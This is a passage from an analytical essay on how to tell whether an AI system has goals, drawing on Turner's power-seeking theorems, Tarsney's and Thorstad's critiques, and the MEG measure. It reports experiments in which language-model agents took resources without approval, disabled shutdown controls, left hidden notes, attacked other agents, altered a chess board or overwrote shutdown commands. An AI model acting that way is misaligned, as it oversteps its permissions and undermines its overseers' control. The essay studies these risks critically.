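The theorem that Turner and colleagues proved does not require independent rewards. If any four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, right is best in 18 of the 24 orders. The theorem applies when the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, apart from the names of the states, and the agent can't reach either set of futures in any other way. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

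A related result concerns agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually allows it to settle in any of several states. Most ways of rearranging the rewards among states therefore favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Even if we ignore the game's usual score and shuffle the rewards among states, it is usually best to avoid the ghosts, because being caught leaves only one possible state.

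These results are about optimal policies in finite worlds, and few trained systems are optimal. They also require the agent to look ahead. If γ = 0, only the next state matters, so a door with three rooms behind it is no better than a door with one. POWER is also an average over goals, so a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it. Turner and colleagues give an environment where this happens and most goals are better served by not gaining POWER.

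### What a turn to the right shows

So far we have assumed that the agent has a goal and asked where it will go. To apply the second mark, we have to infer from the agent's turn whether it has a goal. How strongly a right turn suggests a goal depends on how often agents without goals turn right. The table compares an agent that perfectly pursues a random goal with three others. For the last column, the agent meets ten such forks, each with four new outcomes.

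| How the other agent chooses | Its chance of going right | Odds after one right turn | Odds after ten right turns in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses a coin at the fork | 1/2 | 1.5 to 1 for a goal | About 58 to 1 for a goal |
| It drifts into one of the four outcomes at random | 3/4 | Even | Even |
| It always takes the branch with more options | 1 | 4 to 3 against a goal | About 18 to 1 against a goal |

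In the first row, an agent with a goal goes right with probability 3/4 and the coin-tosser with probability 1/2, so a right turn favours a goal by 1.5 to 1. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of a goal at 60%. With n outcomes on the right, the ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which never reaches 2, so a single turn toward the side with more outcomes is always weak evidence of a goal.

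Moving toward more options does not distinguish an agent with a goal from an object that drifts at random. A balloon that floats through a building and comes to rest at random in one of four equally large rooms, three of them on the right, goes right three times in four. Right is the best direction for most goals because most of the rooms are there, and the balloon is most likely to go right for the same reason.

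The third row is the hardest to reconcile with Grace's gloss. A fixed habit of taking the richer branch produces right turns more reliably than a goal does, because an agent with a goal should sometimes find what it wants on the left. Ten right turns in a row therefore suggest a habit more than a goal. A single left turn would be more informative, because the habit never produces one.

An agent that always keeps its options open may have a goal, namely to have options. If so, options are its end rather than a means, and the argument from convergence no longer explains why it gathers them. An agent that keeps options as a means would differ from this one in sometimes using up what it has gathered.

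### Hoarding without a goal, and goals without hoarding

Something can gather resources without having a goal of its own. A reservoir accumulates water, which is useful for drinking, farming and generating electricity, and a backup program copies every file it finds, though it may never restore one. Both serve other people's purposes, while a snowball rolling downhill gathers snow without serving anyone's purpose.

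Other systems gather resources because training taught them to, whether or not it still helps. The game agent that kept collecting spare keys after there were more keys than chests is a clear case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes one way people could cause this. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A manager might, for instance, reward a sales program for new contacts as well as for sales. In a simple example constructed for the paper, even a slight confusion of the two led to severe misalignment. Such a system may well be goal-directed, but its gathering isn't evidence of some further goal.

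An agent can also pursue a goal without gathering resources or keeping its options open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay her. If Sia's only goal were to end her own existence and she could do it at once, she would have no reason to survive either. Modest goals give little reason to gather resources, because a system whose goal is to keep one room at 20 degrees needs only a limited amount of heating. Some goals even require giving things up. A chess player may sacrifice the queen to force checkmate, and a philanthropist may hope to give away everything before dying.

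An agent is more likely to gather resources and keep its options open when its goals are distant and ambitious, especially where resources are easy to acquire. The argument about AI risk concerns goals of this kind, so this behavior is a more useful sign there than as a general test of goal-directedness. Even there, an observer has to be able to tell what counts as a resource.

### What counts as a resource when nobody knows the goal

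A key is a resource only to someone facing a locked door. Gallow notes that power is useful by definition if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost. But in that sense, birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful, as long as they cost nothing. The definition also depends on the agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know those ends won't recognise power when the agent acquires it.

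Counting options doesn't avoid this problem, because the count depends on how we describe the world. If the robot in the corner had a panel of ten lamps that it could set in a single move, it could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of light. That would give it at least ten bits of empowerment, far more than it would gain by leaving the corner, but almost nobody would say that the lamps had made it powerful.

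Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness against Turner's theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. Either that is right, and we can make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states doesn't matter, and we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

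The second answer is surely better. People give machines goals that concern deliveries, profits or proofs, and hardly any of these depend on which sheep a machine is counting. But giving that answer means restricting the goals before counting the options, a step that the second mark seemed to make unnecessary.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much can be shown without such a restriction. He treats an option as a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean four different things. His "random agent" maximises expected utility for a randomly chosen utility function. The random choice favours no outcome in advance and excludes only indifference to everything.

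| One position gives more power than another if its lotteries | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other's and some more | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |
| Extend beyond the other's in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Include a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled, and some more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
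| Extend in every direction beyond such a copy | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

Money comes closest to helping an agent with every possible goal, since it raises the chance of success at almost all of them. Survival usually meets at least the first definition, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. But few real choices fit either of the first two definitions, because most close some options while opening others.

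Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will prefer. His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent may rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it may raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each. Suppose the agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its best expected value is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. If it instead values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it can expect 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. The power to prevent an outcome is more useful than the power to promote one if the agent is easy to please, but less useful if it is hard to please, so we can't say which power is greater without knowing something about the goal.

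### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom wrote that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both reject that inference. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't trying to become one, because the time matters more to him than the money. Thorstad could use the contents of a bank, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims:

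- *Goal Realization*: some things would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument about AI risk depends on the third claim. Treating resource gathering as a mark of goal-directedness requires only something like the second, but an observer who relies on the first will expect agents with goals to gather more than they do.

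Gallow tested the claim about pursuit by supposing that Sia's desires are random. In a one-off decision between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, a bias appears toward those that leave less to chance. Sia values an act at its expected utility. If her liking for each result varies independently with standard deviation σ, the value she puts on act A varies with standard deviation

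σ × √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that A leads to result W. For an act with one certain result, this is σ. For an act with four equally likely results, it is σ/2, because likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several acts, and also more often the worst. Gallow's illustration has three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen, so the bias can be slight. It doesn't obviously favour gathering, either. Improving her own mind might leave *more* to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would then decide.

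Gallow found two more biases, toward keeping one's desires unchanged and toward acts that allow more choices later. The second fits the result at the fork, where right was better only because a choice came after it. He does not think this bias amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. The bias toward unchanged desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks the more basic question of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. He doubts that existing accounts, such as the view that it means raising the goal's probability, support the frightening versions of convergence.

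Thorstad's main complaint about Turner's theorem is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on rearrangements of it. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and 2 or less to everything else. It will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if its makers could easily have produced one of them by accident. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. That behavior is closer than avoiding shutdown to what the argument about risk requires.

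Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He accepts that convergence predicts little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and would have to give up a quiet life to try. But an agent with a good chance of *near-absolute* power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, doesn't have to compare different kinds of power. That ability would help with almost any goal, so most agents would want it unless they were already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry. One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's, however. If four friends all like the same pizza and each would give way if another asked for something else, each of them has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when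 they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney's defence is convincing for agents that have goals and a real chance of near-absolute power. It gives less support for using resource gathering as a mark of goal-directedness, because the systems we can test today have much less opportunity to gain power.

Thorstad also doubts that training would produce the required goals. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it would take an experiment to find out what a model does when a useful resource is available and nobody has mentioned it.

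### Language models with something to take

Yufei He and colleagues built an early test of this kind in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which asked whether training language models by reinforcement learning makes them more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko thought such tests often covered only one kind of behaviour or put the models under unusual pressure. They wanted tests set in ordinary office work, where a model could take something for itself but nothing in the prompt hinted at it.

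Ten models each did seven tasks on a simulated computer, and every task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved taking resources. A model could cover a budget shortfall with another team's credits without the finance department's approval, submit a computing job through a higher-priority account that wasn't assigned to it, or move tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. The other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for later sessions. Each task came in eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the main result didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

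The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions are more informative than the total.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
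| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took shortcuts, but blocking the honest route changed it a lot. In most of the runs labelled as shortcuts whose records supported that label, the model had tried the official procedure first.

The last two rows come closest to testing the second mark. A fixed habit of taking whatever is available would produce about as many shortcuts when they are useless as when they are useful. The models almost stopped taking them when they were useless, as a rat with a goal stops pressing the lever when pressing no longer brings food. So the models probably took shortcuts for a purpose, and this comparison is much better evidence of that than the total of 86. But the purpose was to complete a task that a user had set. The experiment doesn't show that the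 models had goals of their own, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users. They also warn that blocking the official route changes more than one thing, because the model must then be able to find a way round.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by language models on a simulated 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt described the surroundings and the possible actions but gave no goal, not even survival.

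The agents gathered energy anyway. One running on GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. In a larger simulation with many agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Judged by whether they gather resources and keep their options open, the GPT-4.1-mini agents would count as less goal-directed from then on, but they may simply have had all the energy they needed.

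Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. Each could attack the other and take its energy, or share its own. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell to 16.7%. The percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model and prompt, so the exact figures mean little. The drop is still large enough to cast doubt on the phrase "survival instinct", because the energy, the danger and the available actions were the same under both prompts. If GPT-4o attacked in order to survive, it is odd that a different description changed its behavior so much. It may instead have been continuing the kind of story that each prompt suggested.

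### What the chimpanzee studies got wrong

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a general case for this sort of caution in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals that people don't want them to have) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such episodes delighted researchers, but they seldom counted how often the signs made no sense. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim may only have learned that a flurry of signs brought food sooner. In his most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

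Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in many studies of scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and the use of words such as "knows" and "wants" without first showing that they apply. They do not dismiss the risk, and they accept that models could learn from human writing how to amass resources and power. This matters for the second mark because a model that imitates acquisitive people will gather resources whether or not it has a use for them.

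They note that studies of power-seeking often measure something else, such as whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one study, models playing chess against a very strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that normal play couldn't win. In another, models working through mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. Cheating at chess doesn't gather resources, and a model that overwrites a shutdown command may do so only to finish the problems.

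Most of these criticisms apply to the energy simulation. Masumori and Ikegami quote an agent's stated reasons for attacking as evidence of what drove it, and their title uses a word from biology that suggests a cause. The simulation also lacks a version in which energy is worthless, which would have shown whether the agents gathered it for any reason. *Instrumental Choices* does better because it includes such a version and scores actions instead of explanations. It also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, a distinction that Summerfield and colleagues insist on.

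Even so, its most suggestive detail comes from a single run of the budget task. The model GLM-5.1 had cut costs as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short, so it moved exactly 500 credits from another team without approval. An agent hoarding credits would have had no reason to stop there, but one transfer can't show whether the model took only what it needed or merely copied the number it saw.

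## A mouse that usually walks towards the cheese

Suppose a mouse walks toward a piece of cheese four times out of five and away from it otherwise. It gathers no resources and is only fairly consistent, so neither sign of goal-directedness in Grace's description fits it well, but most people would say that it is after the cheese. Someone who assumes this will predict the mouse's next move better than someone who guesses. Some researchers have therefore tried instead to define a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does.

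### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

This view comes from Dennett's philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which Dennett calls stances. In the *physical stance*, we use the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But to predict what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

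In the *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world, and predict that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. This seldom tells us exactly what it will do, but it rules out a lot. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and someone who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

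A thermostat is about the simplest thing to which anyone would apply the intentional stance. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder and so turns on the boiler. An engineer can explain the thermostat without this story, but Dennett thought that it differed from a person only in degree, though a very large one. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to other equipment, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. But if we give it eyes that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, there are far fewer other jobs it could do, and it changes its internal state to suit its surroundings when they change.

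Dennett also considered a lectern. Someone could claim that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the desire to fit. Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict its behaviour. The same reasoning excludes the robot that only twitches.

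In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter rule, under which we may speak of beliefs and desires only when this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He thought this would stop Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". His rule resembles Grace's first mark, consistency, if that means serving the same end. A person who takes the lift one day, climbs the stairs the next and on the third asks a colleague to go has done three things connected only by the wish for coffee. A thermostat's acts all have something else in common, because the same switch responds to the same temperature each time.

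### An agent or a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares how well it can be explained as a *device*, which follows a rule connecting its inputs directly to its outputs, or as an *agent*, which does what serves some goal. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a wish to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is borderline, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is shorter than the enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device. Hubinger's structural definition would exclude this network because it doesn't search.

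The observer starts by giving the two kinds of explanation equal probability. If agents as a class give the observed path a probability of M_agent, and devices give it M_device, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Langosco and colleagues later made a similar comparison to decide whether their game-playing systems had goals.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 combinations with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It usually takes a best move but sometimes makes a mistake, and the calculation averages over all error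 rates. The table gives the *misfit* of each explanation, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path, so lower is better.

| Path | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
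| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The difference between the two misfits gives the odds. For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so an agent is about 940 times as likely as a device.

These verdicts match most people's intuitions, and the long detour shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent. But they depend on which explanations the observer allows. The path that turned from one balloon to another counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals. With a single fixed goal, the misfit of the agent explanation rose from 30.3 to 92.1, far worse than that of the device explanation. People often change their minds on the way somewhere, so it makes sense to allow this, but the observer can't derive that choice from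 the path itself.

The random path shows a different weakness: the method has no third category, so it assigns a 92% probability to a device even though neither explanation fits well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would produce a misfit of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than that of either explanation.

The experiments also leave out much of what Dennett meant by the intentional stance. The general definition allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings, but the agents in the grid knew the whole maze, and their mistakes were random. Real mistakes often come from false beliefs. A weak chess player may fall into the same trap every week. We can predict this if we know what the player overlooks, but not if we know only how often the player makes mistakes.

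The four goals were also chosen by hand. To consider every computable goal and device, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions more weight. As with Kosoy's measure, counting only length leaves a loophole, because a goal plus a short planning program is a device. Counting running time as well removes this loophole, but it can penalize devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues then propose counting the length of each goal twice, but they don't explain why they chose that number.

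### The most random mouse that does equally well

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, kept Dennett's idea but treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between two categories. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is. A choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0.69 for the toss of a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome.

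In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw a *causal model*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here S is the side the cheese is on, D is the mouse's move and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects both D and T, and D affects T.
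2. Propose that D is a decision and that it serves a utility U, which depends on T. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. For every expected utility that the mouse could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and subtract how well blind guessing predicts them.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

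MEG(π) = the largest value of E[ln m(D | what D depends on) − ln(1/n)],

where m can be any of the policies from step 3, n is the number of available moves and E is the average over what the system under study actually does. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

The third step uses the most random policy because any other choice would assume something about the mouse besides how well it does. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time might fail only when the cheese is on the left, but we wouldn't expect this just from knowing that it likes cheese. The step covers every level of success because otherwise only a perfect mouse could count as goal-directed. The best policy never walks away from the cheese, so it gives each mistake a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single mistake would ruin the prediction.

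For this mouse, the policies from step 3 have a simple form. They walk toward the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. A mouse that walks toward the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The matching policy has β = ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^−β is 1/2 and 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is

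0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Blind guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that never fails.

| How often the mouse walks toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 60% of the time | 0.02 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

An 80% success rate gives only 28% of the maximum score, since a mouse moving at random would succeed half the time. A mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because we can predict its moves just as well by supposing that it wants to avoid cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

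If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always turns right gets it half the time. Assuming that the mouse likes cheese, to any degree, predicts its moves no better than guessing, so it has a MEG of zero. In this case, MEG measures how consistently the mouse's moves serve a goal, and always making the same move doesn't raise the score.

Unlike MEG, the definition by Kenton and colleagues only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Their method finds an agent in the mouse example only if someone has labelled certain variables in the model as "mechanisms". MEG gives the same score with or without those labels.

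### Three properties and a theorem about nearer goals

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score has three properties.

The first is that the scale of the utility makes no difference. Counting the cheese as 2 instead of 1, or adding 100 to every outcome, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method, which fixes β at 1 and puts the utilities directly into the formula, lacks this property. Under that method, a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more strongly directed at cheese worth 2 than at cheese worth 1. The average logarithm would be −0.018 for cheese worth 2 and −0.13 for cheese worth 1, although the mouse behaved the same way in both cases.

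Second, the score is zero for a system that acts at random and reaches its maximum when there is only one best policy and the system follows it. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of moves available at each one, so a system that makes ten choices between two moves can score up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer task can provide more evidence.

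The third property is that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. If the mouse's moves don't affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is pure guessing, so it gives no improvement over guessing and the score is zero. A mouse therefore can't score for wanting the sun to rise, even though the sun always rises.

When nobody knows the goal, we can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. If utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three functions to try: utility is higher with the cheese, lower with it, or the same either way. We can then ask whether a system is directed at a certain *variable* without guessing which value it is directed towards. For example, we might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to influence its users' tastes,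 but not know in which direction.

A theorem then connects distant goals with nearer ones. Suppose that a system's decisions D can affect a later outcome T only by way of something in between, X. Then

MEG of D toward T ≤ MEG of D toward X.

The proof gives each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. Every policy has the same expected value under this new utility as before, so any policy that was the most random for its level of success still is. Every prediction available for the distant goal is therefore also available for the nearer one, so the best prediction for the nearer goal is at least as good as the best for the distant goal.

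For example, suppose someone wants to be in Paris next Friday, and their actions today can affect whether they get there only by affecting whether they have a ticket tomorrow night. Their behaviour today must then look at least as strongly directed at having the ticket as at being in Paris. MacDermott and colleagues call goals like having the ticket *pseudo-terminal goals*, because from outside they look like ends in themselves. The same reasoning applies if we replace the ticket with the whole state of the world tomorrow. A system with plans for next week must also score as directed at tomorrow's state, so a tester does not have to wait a week for evidence.

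The theorem gives some support to the idea that an agent pursuing an end will also pursue the means to it, but much less than is needed to show that goal-directed agents gather resources. A traveller who can also drive to Paris may ignore the ticket, and an agent seldom depends entirely on money. The theorem doesn't apply when only some of the agent's influence on its goal passes through one thing, because the agent may then want that thing in some circumstances and not in others.

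### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a larger example, CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square upward. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment started with policies that made the best move most of the time and added more and more mistakes. It scored each policy twice, once against the game's own reward and once against the best utility function that a small neural network could find. With an error rate of 10%, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1. At 50% they fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero.

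The fall is what one would hope for, but the gap between the two scores is odd. The policies came from the game's reward, yet some invented utility function predicted them about ten times as well. The likely reason is how MEG models mistakes. Its model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so they almost never step off a cliff. The policies in the experiment erred at the same rate everywhere, including beside the cliff. Orseau and colleagues built random mistakes into their agents, but MEG treats worse mistakes as rarer, so a policy that doesn't fit this pattern will score low for the goal it was built to pursue.

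In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The policy was always the best one for its task.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the game's reward | Best score the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gave a lower score, because more policies do well at an easy task and success is then weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the agent still went to the nearest of the four goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. The measure therefore attributed a narrower goal to the agent than the one it had. In the first row, the network found a lower score than the game's reward gives, so its search can miss the best answer. MacDermott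 and colleagues therefore treat its result as a lower bound.

### One mouse with several scores

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that calculating their measure requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. They add that the calculation may be impractical in large environments.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for cheese, but if we let utility depend on the direction it turns, "turn right" predicts every move and the mouse scores the full 0.69. The same holds for any *deterministic* policy (one that involves no chance), because some utility function over the system's own actions always fits it perfectly. This is Shah's objection again, and MEG avoids it only if the tester leaves the system's actions out of the goal. Other proposals penalise complicated goals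 instead. The choice of variables can also hide a goal. A mouse looking for warmth may score close to zero if the tester measures only cheese. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables contain little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores. For example, two mice might follow the same rules in every square of a maze except the first, where one turns left and the other turns right. Both would head straight for cheese in the left half and wander at random in the right half. But each mouse only encounters the half it turned into, so the first scores high and the second scores close to nothing.

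This happens because MEG averages only over the situations that the system actually reaches, which matters for Grace's first mark. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for cheese only because the cheese is equally often on either side. Without any change in the mouse, its score would be 0.37 if the cheese were on the right 90% of the time, and 0.69 if it were always there. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always in the direction the agent went until the experimenters moved it.

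So MEG gives a precise meaning to serving the same end across situations, but someone still has to choose the situations, as with the simpler consistency score for the tic-tac-toe players. MacDermott and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the environment and measuring behaviour afterwards, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires, to separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. They left this for later work. They also thought that looking inside a system might help to find which variables are relevant to its goals and give answers that still hold when the situation changes, but they judged that such methods were not yet ready.

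### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

In August 2025, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard argued against measures of this kind in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

Suppose first that there is no cheese. No strategy can then be better than any other, so wandering about looks the same as pursuing cheese as well as possible. The third property covers this case, and the MEG score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded instead that MEG makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. They acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed" toward the missing cheese. That is true only in the sense that all of them score zero. MEG measures how much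 a goal improves our predictions, not how close a system comes to the highest possible score, and here the goal doesn't improve them at all. The same answer applies to their example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, as they partly accept.

Next they replaced the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They thought the zero-influence result might or might not help, depending on how one draws the model. As MacDermott and colleagues state it, the result applies only if no chain of arrows leads from the mouse's move to the utility, and someone could draw an arrow from the move to the mouse's fate. But the reasoning behind the result gives a score of zero even with that arrow. Every policy ends in the hole, so all have the same expected utility, and the most random one is pure guessing. The mouse can score only if we add another variable, such as its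 route to the hole. The objection therefore shows only that the answer depends on the chosen variables, which MacDermott and colleagues had already admitted.

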